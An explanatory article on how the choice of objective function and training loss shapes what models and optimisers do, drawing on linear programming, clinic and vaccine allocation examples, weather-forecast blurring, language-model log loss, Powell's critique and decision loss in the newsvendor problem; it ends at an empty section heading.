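# Why the choice of objective function matters: the gap between a model's training loss and a decision-maker's goal

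## What objectives, constraints and losses are

An objective function assigns a number to every possible choice or outcome. An optimiser is a procedure, now usually a computer program, that searches for the choice with the largest or smallest number. Planners use the two together to route deliveries, stock warehouses and divide health budgets. People who build machine-learning systems use them to adjust a model until its outputs match recorded data as closely as possible. The number they minimise, called the training loss, measures the mismatch.

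A single decision often involves both uses. A hospital may fit a model to forecast demand, then use an optimiser to draw up the staff rota from that forecast. The rota then depends on two objective functions, and the one used to fit the forecasting model usually does not include wages, waiting times or the number of nurses.

An action is anything the decision-maker can choose, such as a rota or a dose. An outcome is what follows from the action, often partly by chance. A constraint is a condition an action must meet to be allowed, however well it scores. *Constrained Optimization for Decision Making in Health Care Using Python* (Leung, Yousefi and colleagues, 2023) uses a health budget to explain why a planner needs both an objective and constraints. If there were no spending limit, the best plan would fund every programme. The planner also needs an objective to rank plans by how much good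 they do patients.

Large organisations long planned without an explicit objective. Dantzig (1981), in *Reminiscences About the Origins of Linear Programming*, recalls how the US Air Force drew up its plans in 1946, when he was mathematical adviser to its comptroller. He gives the example of assigning 70 men to 70 jobs. The 4,900 possible pairings of man and job can be combined into 70! complete assignments, more than 10^100, so nobody could score them all and pick the best. Those in charge narrowed the choice with ad hoc ground rules instead. By mid-1947 Dantzig had decided to make the objective explicit, and that summer he proposed the simplex method, an algorithm that finds the best plan without listing every possibility. The idea of an objective function was older, as Cottle (2024) points out in *George B. Dantzig*, but using it in military planning was new. In a later account, *Linear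 Programming*, Dantzig attributes the long neglect of explicit objectives mainly to computation, since there was little point in stating a goal when no one could calculate how to reach it.

### The linear program

The kind of problem that came out of this work, the linear program, is still the plainest case of an objective with constraints. In symbols:

minimise c·x subject to Ax = b, x ≥ 0

Here x lists the quantity of each activity, and these quantities are the only numbers the planner controls. The list c holds the cost of one unit of each activity. The objective function is the total cost, c·x, which multiplies each quantity by its unit cost and adds up the results. Each row of the table A, together with the matching entry of b, is one constraint. The row shows how much of some resource a unit of each activity uses, and the entry in b is the amount the total must equal. The last condition,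 x ≥ 0, rules out negative quantities.

The form also covers maximisation and inequality constraints. To maximise something, the planner flips the signs in c. To write "at most 40 hours" as an equation, the planner adds a variable for unused hours, so that used and unused hours total 40.

"Linear" means that doubling an activity doubles both its cost and its use of resources. When Dantzig presented the idea in 1948, the statistician Harold Hotelling objected that the world is nonlinear. According to Cottle, John von Neumann replied on Dantzig's behalf that people should use the model only if their application satisfies its axioms.

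In this problem, only c represents what the planner wants, unless the planner also writes some goals into the constraints. Everything else describes what is possible.

### A clinic with 40 nurse-hours

A hypothetical clinic has 40 nurse-hours to divide between two treatments. Treatment A takes 1 hour per patient and adds 0.2 years of life, and at most 28 patients can use it. Treatment B takes 4 hours per patient and adds 2 years of life, and at most 8 patients can use it. If x₁ patients get A and x₂ get B, the constraints are x₁ + 4x₂ ≤ 40, 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 28 and 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 8.

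On a graph the allowed plans fill a five-sided region, and a linear objective always reaches its best value at one of the corners (sometimes at others as well, if there is a tie). So it is enough to compare five plans:

| Plan | Nurse-hours | Patients | Life-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 28 A | 28 | 28 | 5.6 |
| 28 A and 3 B | 40 | 31 | 11.6 |
| 8 A and 8 B | 40 | 16 | 17.6 |
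| 8 B | 32 | 8 | 16.0 |

A manager who maximises the number of patients treated first fills every place on treatment A, because A takes only an hour per patient, and spends the remaining 12 hours on three patients for B. This plan treats 31 patients and gains 11.6 life-years. A manager who maximises life-years treats all eight B patients first, because B yields 0.5 life-years per hour and A yields 0.2, and uses the remaining 8 hours for A. This plan treats 16 patients and gains 17.6 life-years. If the manager minimises cost with no service requirement, the problem is badly posed, and the optimal plan is to treat nobody.

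The optimiser, the treatments and the data are the same in all three cases. Only c has changed.

If the manager minimises cost but must treat at least 20 patients, the cheapest plan is to treat 20 patients with A and none with B, which gains only 4 life-years. This plan treats patients only because the constraint requires it. Combining two objectives doesn't guarantee a compromise either. Suppose the manager scores each plan by its number of patients plus w points per life-year. The 31-patient plan scores highest for any w below 2.5, and the 16-patient plan scores highest for any w above 2.5. The plans in between score as well as these two only when w is exactly 2.5.

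Changing the objective does not always change the plan. Leung and colleagues work through a problem of the same form, in which a planner divides $10 billion among three HIV programmes to gain the most quality-adjusted life-years (years of life weighted by how healthy people are during them). The best plan provides community education to the maximum of 3 million people and preventive medication to the minimum of 10,000, and spends the rest on antiretroviral treatment for about 65,900. With their figures, a planner who only wanted to reach as many people as possible would choose the same plan, because education is also the cheapest programme per person and preventive medication the most expensive. In the clinic, the two goals lead to different plans because the treatment that reaches the most people per hour does the least good per hour.

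Vaccine planners faced the clinic's problem during the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Optimal vaccine allocation for COVID-19 in the Netherlands*, Miura, Leung and colleagues (2021) used Dutch data from October 2020 and assumed enough vaccine for 80% of the population. Their algorithm allocates one person's vaccination at a time to the age group where it most reduces the chosen outcome. To reduce infections, it uses a weight for each group that the researchers estimate from routine surveillance. To reduce deaths, they multiply each group's weight by its risk of dying once infected.

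That one multiplier changes who is vaccinated first. Minimising infections gives the more effective vaccines to people aged 21 to 30, who contributed heavily to the spread. Minimising deaths starts with the over-60s and finishes with them before moving to anyone younger, which matched actual Dutch policy. The plan that was best at preventing infections was inefficient at preventing deaths, and vice versa, with the widest gaps early on, when vaccine was scarce. However, the algorithm looks for the best next dose rather than the best complete plan, so its advantage can disappear as the stock grows. With a different mix of vaccines, the plan built to minimise infections ended up preventing about as many of them as the other two plans.

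Researchers studying who should get COVID-19 vaccines first chose different objectives. *Learning from the COVID-19 pandemic*, a review of 94 such studies, found that 80 minimised deaths, 56 minimised cases or infections, 22 minimised hospitalisations and 10 minimised years of life lost. These counts add up to more than 94, so many of the studies must have tried more than one objective. Better surveillance would not have settled which objective to prefer. Stuart, Fraser-Hurt and colleagues (2022), in *How to do (or not to do)… health resource allocations*, write that the choice depends on what one considers most important, and they place it in the step of the analysis that involves policymakers most.

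### True and proxy objectives

The clinic's manager may not want any of those numbers for its own sake. Perhaps she wants the town's sick to be well looked after, which means gaining life-years but also relieving pain, being fair and retaining nurses. The true objective is what a decision-maker wants, whether or not anyone has written it down. A proxy objective is a measurable stand-in that the optimiser works on instead. Most objectives in practice are probably proxies to some degree, and how much harm that does depends on what the proxy leaves out and how strongly the proxy is optimised.

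The first large test of the simplex method, in the autumn of 1947, was to find the cheapest diet that met a person's nutritional needs. Dantzig (1990) reports in *The Diet Problem* that nine clerks with desk calculators needed about 120 man-days to solve it, and that the resulting diet cost $39.69 a year at 1939 prices. In BCG Henderson Institute's *The Irrational Decision with Ben Recht*, Benjamin Recht, a professor of electrical engineering and computer science at Berkeley, says "you wouldn't call that a diet" of the minimum-cost solution, which he describes as flour, navy beans, cabbage and evaporated milk.

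In the early 1950s Dantzig's doctor told him to lose weight, and he decided to use a linear program to choose his meals. He limited the diet to 1,500 calories a day and, because hunger makes diets hard to keep, set out to maximise the feeling of fullness. He measured fullness as the weight of a food minus the weight of the water in it. The first solution looked strange but edible except for 500 gallons of vinegar. His data source listed vinegar as containing no water, so the formula counted all of its weight as filling. He removed vinegar from the list, and the next solution included 200 bouillon cubes a day, because the published nutritional requirements set no upper limit on salt. His doctor explained that most people had enough sense not to eat too much of it. When he limited bouillon to three cubes, the solution included two pounds of bran, and when he limited bran, it included two pounds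 of blackstrap molasses. His wife Anne then took the few good ideas from the menus and wrote a diet herself, and he lost 22 pounds.

This is one man's recollection, told for laughs nearly forty years later. In his account, the optimiser solved the problem on the punch cards each time, and the faults lay in how the problem was specified. Only the vinegar came from a wrong number. The bouillon came from a missing constraint, one so obvious that no one had written it down. The later menus suggest that dry weight was never a very good measure of what he wanted from a meal.

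### Predictions, training losses and decision rules

So far the life-years have been certain, but in practice treatment B might give half its patients four years and the other half none. The expected value of an uncertain quantity is the average of its possible values, each weighted by its probability. For treatment B, it is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2 life-years. When outcomes are uncertain, a planner usually optimises the expected value of the objective.

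The clinic could get that figure of 2 from a predictive model, which is a function that takes facts about a case, such as a patient's age and test results, and returns an estimate of something unknown. To fit one, an analyst picks a family of functions and a training loss, then uses an optimiser to find the function in that family with the smallest average loss on past cases. The most common training loss for quantities is squared error. If a patient gained 2 life-years, forecasts of 1.5 and 2.5 both have a loss of 0.25. This loss doesn't account for nurse-hours or the limit on places. The choice of loss also determines whether the forecast estimates an average or something else.

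A forecast does not by itself fix an action. For that the clinic needs a decision rule, a function from what is known to the action taken; when decisions follow one another, the usual name is a policy. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a book on machine learning, derives the best rule for the simplest case, in which the answer is yes or no. Write loss(answer, truth) for the cost of giving an answer when the truth is as stated. With x for the available evidence, the rule that makes the expected loss smallest is to answer yes whenever

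P(yes given x) / P(no given x) ≥ [loss(yes, no) − loss(no, no)] / [loss(no, yes) − loss(yes, yes)]

The left side is the odds of a yes, which a model can estimate from data. The right side contains only costs, which someone has to supply.

The book's example is a search for a very rare signal. A false alarm loses 100, a correct detection gains 1,000,000, and answering no gains or loses nothing whether or not a signal is present. The right side is then 100 divided by 1,000,000, so the searcher should answer yes even when the odds of a signal are only 1 to 10,000. If the loss is instead 1 for any wrong answer and 0 for any right one, the right side becomes 1, and the searcher should answer yes only when a signal is at least as likely as not. A searcher using this second loss would dismiss a reading with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being real, even though answering yes would have an expected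 gain of about 900 under the original payoffs.

Both searchers can use the same model because its odds are, by assumption, correct. Real forecasts contain errors, and the training loss determines which errors the fitting process prioritises reducing. *Deep Learning for Sequential Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that the dominant approach in many applications is still predict-then-optimise, which means fitting a forecast first and then giving it to an optimiser as if it were true. *Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026), a tutorial for operations researchers, reports that smaller prediction errors do not always lead to better decisions, either in theory or in experiments, although the expectation that they will is part of the approach's appeal.

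## What a training loss puts into a model

Suppose the clinic wants a model that predicts how many life-years a patient will gain from treatment B. The analyst starts with the records of N past patients. For patient n, xₙ is what the clinic knew before treatment, such as age and test results, and yₙ is the number of life-years the patient then gained. The analyst then picks a family of functions f(x, θ), where θ is a list of numbers called parameters. In a straight-line model, θ contains a slope and an intercept, and each choice of the two gives a different line.

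If ℓ is the training loss for one patient, fitting is the search for the θ with the smallest average over the records:

minimise over θ: (1/N) Σₙ ℓ(f(xₙ, θ), yₙ)

Statisticians call this average the empirical risk, and the method empirical risk minimisation. The analyst would rather minimise the true risk, the expected loss on patients the clinic has not yet seen. Nobody can calculate that, so the analyst minimises the average loss on past patients instead.

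For a straight line fitted by squared error, a formula gives the best θ. A neural network, a function built from many layers of simple calculations, usually has no such formula. Instead, the computer starts from random parameters, works out which small change to each one would lower the average loss, makes those changes and repeats. A good fit to old cases does not guarantee good predictions on new ones. The tongue-in-cheek essay *A Surprising Development in the Study of Multi-layer Parameterized Graphical Function Approximators* says the big empirical surprise of the previous decade was that a good fit usually does carry over to new cases, given enough examples, computing power and engineering skill.

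### Which statistic each loss picks out

The simplest possible model ignores x and gives every patient the same forecast a. If five past patients gained 0, 0, 1, 3 and 6 life-years, the best value of a depends on the loss.

With squared error, the average loss is the average of (y − a)². Its slope with respect to a is −2 times the average of (y − a), which is zero only when a is the mean of y.

Absolute error is the distance between the forecast a and the outcome y. Raising a by a tiny amount adds that amount to the error for every patient whose outcome is below a and subtracts it for every patient whose outcome is above. The total error stops falling once as many outcomes lie below a as above it, so the best forecast is the median.

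Pinball loss gives a penalty of τ for each unit by which the forecast is too low and 1 − τ for each unit by which it is too high, where τ is a number between 0 and 1 that the analyst sets. For each unit of a small increase in the forecast a, the average loss gains (1 − τ) times the share of patients below a and drops by τ times the share above. These amounts are equal when the share below is τ, so the average loss is lowest at the τ-quantile. A shop that loses nine times as much on a missed sale as on an unsold item would set τ to 0.9.

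Log loss applies to models that give a probability q(y) to every possible outcome y. The loss is −log q(y) for the outcome that occurred. If each outcome occurs with frequency p(y), moving a small amount of probability from outcome i to outcome j lowers the average loss whenever p(j)/q(j) is greater than p(i)/q(i). The average loss is therefore lowest when this ratio is the same for every outcome. Since the p's and the q's both add up to 1, the ratio must then be 1, so the best q is the whole distribution p.

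| Training loss | What the best model outputs | For the five patients |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Mean | 2 |
| Absolute error | Median | 1 |
| Pinball loss, τ = 0.9 | 0.9-quantile | 6 |
| Log loss | Full distribution | 40% on 0; 20% each on 1, 3 and 6 |

When the model does use x, the same reasoning applies separately to each kind of patient. With enough data and a flexible enough family of functions, a model trained on squared error predicts the mean life-years of patients with the same age and test results. If the family is too rigid to fit every group, the loss determines which groups have the larger errors.

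None of the five patients gained 2 life-years, so a model can achieve the lowest possible squared error and still predict an outcome that never occurs.

### Weather forecasts that are too smooth

Weather forecasting shows this on a large scale. In 2023 several research groups released neural networks, the best known being Google DeepMind's GraphCast, that forecast global weather up to ten days ahead about as well as the leading physics-based model, or better. These networks learned from ERA5, a reconstruction of the weather since 1979. The early ones gave a single forecast and were usually trained to minimize squared error.

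Their forecasts look blurred. Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, give a short derivation of why. Scale the weather at one place so that it has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let the forecast have standard deviation σ and correlation ρ with what happens. Its expected squared error is then

σ² + 1 − 2σρ

which is smallest when σ = ρ. If the correlation is 0.6, a forecast that varies as much as real weather has an expected error of 0.8, while one that varies only 60% as much has an expected error of 0.64. Training on squared error therefore favours the muted forecast.

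Meteorologists call this effect the double penalty. A forecast that puts a storm in slightly the wrong place is wrong both where the storm was and where it wasn't, so leaving the storm out can reduce the total error. The effect is strongest for small features. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) estimates that a displacement of 50 km produces 1,600 times as much squared error for a cluster of thunderstorms as for a planet-sized wave.

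To test the explanation, Subich and colleagues took the published GraphCast and trained it a little further on the same kind of data, with one change to the loss. At each spatial scale, the new loss separates the error from having the wrong amount of variation from the error of having it in the wrong places. Weakening features that the model can't place therefore no longer lowers the loss. In five-day forecasts, the original model had lost a quarter of the natural variation at wavelengths of about 1,250 km. The retrained model stayed realistic down to about 160 km. The researchers used a different cut-off for that limit because the retrained model had slightly too much fine variation. Five days ahead, both versions placed Hurricane Ian within about 125 km of its true position, but the original made it far too weak. Across the tropical cyclones of summer 2022, the two versions had equivalent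 position errors, and retraining removed most of the bias towards weak storms.

The standard score, root mean square error, is barely affected by this difference. *FastNet* (2025) compares two versions of one weather model, the first fine-tuned on squared error and the second on a loss similar to Subich's. The second version blurs far less, but its root mean square error is a few percent higher, so a forecaster choosing by that score would pick the first.

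The effect of blurring on forecasts of extremes is more disputed. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, collected every case in 2018 and 2020 in which temperature or wind broke the local record for that month, including 162,751 heat records in 2020. They compared GraphCast and two other single-forecast networks with HRES, the high-resolution physics model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The networks mostly had smaller errors over all weather, but HRES did better on the records at almost every lead time. The networks' errors on these records grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the networks have a structural problem with weather beyond their training data.

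The training loss could produce much of this pattern without any such problem. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the record* that even a perfect forecast of the mean will understate events selected because they turned out extreme. The mean also includes all the futures in which no record fell, whereas HRES simulates one possible future without averaging. Averaging mutes extremes even when every run obeys the laws of physics. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) found that HRES forecast higher temperatures than the average of 50 runs of the centre's own physics model in more than 80% of record-breaking heat cases.

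Zhang and colleagues anticipated part of this objection by also selecting cases in which the forecast, rather than the observation, broke the record, and HRES still scored better. But that check compares an average with a single run. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) converts every model's forecasts into probabilities by the same statistical method before scoring them. On that basis, the networks, particularly GraphCast and FuXi, were more informative about extremes in most settings, including at record-breaking thresholds. Their forecasts apparently already contained much of the information about extremes, in muted form.

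Since then developers have moved to losses that call for a distribution. A common one is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. The model produces several forecasts x₁, x₂ and so on for the same moment, and the loss is

average of |xⱼ − y| − ½ × average of |xⱼ − xₖ|

where the second average runs over all pairs of forecasts. The first term measures the distance from what happened, and the second gives credit for spread. Treatment B, which gives half its patients four years and the rest none, shows the effect. Two forecasts of 2 score 2 whatever happens. One forecast of 0 and one of 4 are also 2 away on average, but their spread earns a credit of 1, so they score 1. The loss now favours outcomes that can occur over an average that can't.

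Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024), in *AIFS-CRPS*, report results from two versions of the European Centre's own network. Forecasts from the version trained on squared error lose fine detail between one and ten days ahead, while forecasts from the version trained on a variant of CRPS show no visible blurring. The CRPS version also beat the centre's ensemble of physics-based forecasts on most variables and lead times up to about two weeks.

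By October 2026 researchers had tested such systems on record-breaking weather, including a study by Wessel and colleagues of heat over land in 2022. Between 39% and 45% of new records were hotter than every run of the physics model, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2, a network trained on CRPS, and 11–21% for a version of GenCast, another network that produces many forecasts. The gap depends on which data are treated as the truth. Against weather-station measurements, the figures were 62–63% for the physics model and about 50–52% for the networks, and against ERA5 the physics model was better on some measures.

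Van Velthoven and colleagues scored four such networks only on values beyond previous records. In forecasts two days ahead, all four beat the physics runs, by 18–34% for heat and 34–41% for cold. For wind, three were better and a small version of GenCast was 29% worse. Nearly all of WeatherNext 2's gain on heat came from giving less probability to records that never happened. That is useful, but it is a different skill from forecasting the records that did happen. The networks also differ from the physics model in many ways besides their loss, so the retrained GraphCast gives clearer evidence of the loss's effect.

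What a model learns also depends on the quantity to which its designers apply the loss. GenCast still uses squared error as its loss, but its designers add random noise to weather maps and train the network to remove it. Each forecast starts from new random noise, so each run produces a different plausible map.

### Language models and probable text

Language models start out with log loss. They work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* (2025) sets out, the probability of a whole text is a product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

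P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ given x₁) × … × P(x_T given x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

Taking −log turns the product into a sum, with one loss for each token. The loss is 0.69 if the model gave probability 0.5 to the token the writer used, and 4.6 if it gave 0.01. Training adjusts the model's billions of parameters (*Words as Difference Makers*, 2026) to make the average loss small. By the derivation above, the best possible model's probabilities match how often each token follows a given passage in the training text. If 70% of the writers who begin a sentence a certain way finish it with a common mistake, that model gives the mistake a probability of 0.7.

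In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) examined how training a model to predict each item from the ones before it, called autoregression, affects its behaviour when people use it for something else. They predicted that a model would do better when the right answer is probable text, even in tasks where probability should be irrelevant, such as decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Every coded message has exactly one correct decoding, but a model that has only partly worked it out can lower its expected log loss by favouring sentences that people often write.

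"Embers of Autoregression" tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. GPT-4 decoded 51% of ciphers correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words. When it reversed lists of words, the figures were 97% and 53%. Accuracy also depended on how common the task was. Ciphers that shift each letter by 13 places are over 100 times as common in Internet text as ciphers that shift by 12. With a shift of 12, GPT-4 decoded a sentence about something not having been planned from the beginning as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet," though it decoded the same sentence perfectly with a shift of 13.

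McCoy and colleagues deliberately picked tasks on which the models would make mistakes, so the percentages are a poor guide to how the models perform in everyday use. They also left out the later training that makes models follow instructions.

A year later, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of their tests on OpenAI's o1. This model had also been trained with reinforcement learning, which adjusts parameters to raise a reward, in this case for solving reasoning problems. Most of the gap between common and rare tasks had disappeared. For example, o1 made acronyms from the second letters of words, a rare task, with 99.9% accuracy, and from the first letters with 100%. The gap came back on harder versions of two tasks, sorting and ciphers. The probability of the answer also still mattered. Accuracy on ciphers rose from 47% for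 the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable, and o1 used more tokens to reach the improbable ones.

GPT-4 and o1 are now well out of date, and their scores don't show what current models can do. The change between them is more interesting, because part of the pattern faded after OpenAI added a second training objective. That fits the original argument, but the details of o1's training aren't public, and it may have differed from GPT-4 in other ways.

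### Powell's argument

Warren Powell, an emeritus professor at Princeton who works on decisions under uncertainty, draws a much stronger conclusion from the mathematics of fitting. In *If You Want to Know What AI Does*, he argues that a fitted model has no place for a planner's choice of objective or for constraints, which hold the facts about what is possible (he calls these "the physics"). Fitting always has the same objective, which is to bring f(x, θ) close to the recorded y. He compares this with Dantzig's linear program, in which the planner minimises c·x subject to constraints. The planner can choose to minimise costs or lives lost, or to maximise profits or the number of people vaccinated. Powell adds that "we must choose the objective", since nothing else in the problem supplies one.

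From this he infers that deep neural networks can never work towards a goal such as cutting costs or saving lives. He also denies that language models reason and writes that a neural network cannot solve a shortest-path problem. For example, when ChatGPT first appeared, he asked it for the shortest route from his house to the airport. It produced convincing directions with local street names, but the streets didn't connect. Later it told him to use a navigation system such as Google Maps, which explicitly searches for the best route.

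When a model is trained by minimizing empirical risk, its fitted parameters depend only on the data, the loss, the family of functions and the search procedure. If a clinic's wages double or half its nurses leave, none of these changes, so the fitted model stays the same. Two hospitals with opposite priorities that fit the same model to the same records in the same way will get the same forecasts, however large the network is and however well it fits.

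Training can still account for the consequences of a decision, through either the loss or the data. Setting τ to 0.9 makes the loss penalize underestimates nine times as heavily as overestimates. Training a network on routes calculated by a shortest-path program makes matching the data nearly the same goal as giving short routes, at least for journeys like those in the records. Powell's early ChatGPT had presumably learned from text about streets and directions, and its answer resembled that text.

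A neural network can also be given a different objective, as Powell's own framework shows. For a sequence of decisions, the analyst chooses a measure of performance, writes down how the situation changes after each decision, and searches for the policy with the best average result. A policy also has parameters θ to tune. Powell sorts policies into four classes, and the first includes every function that machine learning uses, including neural networks. An analyst could therefore take the network that forecasts the clinic's demand, have it output staffing levels instead, and tune θ to minimise cost in a simulation of the clinic. It would still be a neural network, but its parameters would now reflect the clinic's costs. Powell credits this branch of optimisation with the chess and Go programs that beat trained experts.

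His limit therefore applies to training that reduces a model's mismatch with recorded answers, and he extends it to the networks themselves. The difference between the training method and the network matters for language models because developers now train them on rewards as well as text prediction, as with o1 in 2024. His denial that they reason also looks weaker now. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model solved a famous open problem in mathematics in a single attempt in May 2026. Only experiments can show whether a network trained on some objective goes on to pursue it in new situations.

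Powell has since changed part of his scheme, which ranks AI methods in seven levels. The top level used to hold creativity and judgement, which he regarded as science fiction. His March 2026 revision, in *The 7 levels of AI*, gives that level to systems that combine language models with optimisers. The language model helps to get data into the optimisation model, describe the real problem accurately and explain the resulting plan to the people who must carry it out. The optimiser chooses the plan. Powell has a commercial interest in the idea, because Optimal Dynamics, where he has served as chief innovation officer, uses such combinations and calls them "decision-native agentic systems".

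He still holds that language models cannot make decisions, in the sense of choosing the best option by some measure, and that machines will never set goals. In the combined system, a person still has to specify the plan's goal, but the language model may fill in many of the numbers. If the model misreads a cost, the optimiser will use the wrong figure, just as Dantzig's program used the wrong figure for the water in vinegar.

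## Why a better forecast can give a worse decision

In predict-then-optimise, a forecast that does well on its training loss can still lead to a bad decision. It may estimate a mean when the decision depends on a quantile, or be accurate on average but wrong in the few cases where an accurate forecast would change the decision.

### The newsvendor problem

A newspaper seller has to order the day's papers before she knows how many people will want one. Each paper costs her c, and unsold papers are worthless. Each customer she turns away costs her p, which is more than c. If she orders w papers and demand is D, her expected cost is

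c·w + p·E[max(D − w, 0)]

where E means the expected value. One more paper adds c to her costs for certain. It saves her p only if demand turns out to be higher than w. Write F(w) for the probability that demand is at most w. The extra paper then saves p·(1 − F(w)) on average, and she should keep adding papers until this saving has fallen to c. That happens when

F(w) = (p − c)/p

so the best order is the (p − c)/p quantile of demand.

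Suppose a paper costs 1, a lost sale costs 4, and demand is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The formula gives the 0.75 quantile, which is 75 papers. She misses (100 − w)²/200 sales on average if she orders w papers. If she orders the mean, 50, she misses 12.5 sales, and her expected cost is 50 + 4 × 12.5 = 100. If she orders 75, she misses about 3.1 sales, and her expected cost is 75 + 12.5 = 87.5.

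As a forecast of demand, 75 is much worse than 50, with a mean squared error of about 1,458 against 833. More data would not help a seller who orders the mean, because 50 is already the correct mean. She needs a quantile instead, which she can estimate by minimizing the pinball loss. An unsold paper loses her the 1 she paid for it, and a missed sale loses her 3 (the selling price of 4, less the 1 she saved by not buying the paper), so she should set τ to 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75.

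A seller who knew each day's demand in advance would pay 50 on average. Our seller pays 50 more than that when she orders the mean. Of this extra amount, 37.5 comes from not knowing demand in advance and 12.5 from using the wrong statistic.

### Two roads and a straight line

Liu gives an example in which a forecast estimates the right statistic but still leads to a wrong decision. A driver chooses between two roads. The first always costs 1. The cost of the second depends on an observable condition x, such as the weather, and the records cover values of x from 0 to 8. On average, the second road costs more than 1 when x is below about 1, and less than 1 otherwise. Liu compares two straight-line forecasts of the second road's cost. The least-squares line fits the records much better, but it crosses a cost of 1 at x = 4, so a driver who relies on it wrongly takes the first road when x is between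 about 1 and 4. The other line fits worse but crosses a cost of 1 close to x = 1, so it leads to better decisions.

For example, suppose the second road costs 4.5 on average at x = 0, exactly 1 at x = 1, and 0.5 at every whole number x from 2 to 8.

| | Least-squares line | Worse-fitting line |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost of second road | 2.17 − 0.29x | 1.12 − 0.12x |
| Sum of squared errors | 8.9 | 11.8 |
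| Switching point | x = 4 | x = 1 |
| Extra cost to the driver | 0.5 at x = 2 and at x = 3 | None |

The least-squares line makes its largest error at x = 0, where it predicts 2.17 instead of 4.5. This error doesn't change the decision, because the first road is cheaper either way. The errors at x = 2 and x = 3 are less than half as large, but they push the prediction above 1 when the true cost is 0.5.

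The straight-line model is misspecified, meaning that its family of functions does not contain the process that produced the data. No straight line passes through all of these points, so any line must be wrong somewhere, and squared error penalizes large errors most, whether or not they affect the choice of road. More records of the same kind would produce the same line. A family flexible enough to include the true curve would put the switching point in the right place, given enough data.

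Liu points out that the driver would learn most from records with x between 0 and 2. Records above 4 mainly improve the fit where the better road is already obvious. Liu also considers adding 5 to every cost below x = 1. This doesn't change the best decision, because the second road was already more expensive there, but in the made-up figures it moves the switching point of the least-squares line from 4 to about 4.9.

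The same thing happens outside toy examples. *Autocorrelated Optimize-via-Estimate* (2026) compares forecasting methods on simulated and real data, and reports that the most accurate model often did not give the best decisions. The model that did sometimes had twice the prediction error. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) studies a planner who chooses a treatment by comparing a predicted probability with a threshold. A misspecified model or a badly chosen threshold made the planner's decisions worse even with unlimited data.

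Ordinary forecasting can still be trusted when the model family is right. *Integrated Learning and Robust Optimization* (2026) describes theoretical work in which predict-then-optimise leads to smaller losses than training on the decision itself, if the family is well specified and there is enough data. The ranking can reverse if the family is misspecified.

### Decision loss

The usual way to score a forecast by its consequences is the decision loss, also called regret:

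c·w(ĉ) − c·w(c)

Here c is the list of true costs, as in Dantzig's linear program, and ĉ is the forecast of c. The optimiser returns the plan w(ĉ) when given the forecast, and would have returned w(c) if given the true costs. The formula subtracts the true cost of w(c) from the true cost of w(ĉ), and the result is never negative.

The clinic from the first section, with its 40 nurse-hours, shows how this loss behaves. Treatment A adds 0.2 life-years for 1 hour, and treatment B adds 2 for 4 hours. Suppose the clinic is sure about A but has to forecast B. For a quantity to be maximised, the decision loss is the value of the best plan minus the value of the chosen one. B is the better use of an hour whenever its forecast is above 0.8 life-years, so the forecast affects the plan as follows:

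| Forecast for B | Plan | True life-years | Decision loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | 8 A and 8 B | 17.6 | 0 |
| Between 0 and 0.8 | 28 A and 3 B | 11.6 | 6 |
| Below 0 | 28 A | 5.6 | 12 |

When the true value is 2 life-years, a forecast of 20 is off by 18 but loses nothing, while a forecast of 0.7 is off by only 1.3 and loses 6 life-years. The optimiser picks the same corner of the allowed region for every forecast within a given range, so the loss is constant within that range and jumps at the values where two corners tie.

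If the clinic forecasts the value of both treatments and both forecasts are positive, the plan depends only on their ratio, and it switches where B is forecast to be worth exactly four times as much as A. In larger problems, the space of possible forecasts splits into cones, one for each corner, and a forecast in the same cone as the truth has no decision loss, however far from the truth it is. A small change in a model's parameters therefore usually leaves the decision loss unchanged, which makes it hard to train the model on that loss directly.

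Unlike squared error, decision loss also depends on which number is the forecast and which is the truth. If B really added 0.7 life-years and the clinic had forecast 2, the clinic would lose only 0.5 life-years. In the opposite case, where B adds 2 and the clinic forecasts 0.7, it loses 6.

Prediction error still limits the damage. To see why, split the decision loss into two parts:

c·(w(ĉ) − w(c)) = (c − ĉ)·(w(ĉ) − w(c)) + ĉ·(w(ĉ) − w(c))

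The last term can't be positive, because w(ĉ) minimizes the objective under the forecast ĉ. The decision loss is therefore at most the size of the forecast error times the size of the difference between the plans. For the forecast of 0.7, the error is 1.3 and the plans differ by five B patients, so the bound is 6.5 life-years, compared with an actual loss of 6. No two plans at this clinic differ by more than eight B patients, so the loss from an error of e is at most 8e life-years.

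A perfect forecast therefore always gives a perfect decision in this kind of problem, and a nearly perfect one can't do much harm. Liu also proves that making an error larger in the same direction never reduces the decision loss. So for a single decision, the more accurate of two forecasts can give a worse decision only if the two are wrong in different directions, like 0.7 and 20. Over many decisions, the forecast with the smaller average error can also do worse if its errors fall in the cases that matter, as happened on the two roads.

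### When forecasting the mean is enough

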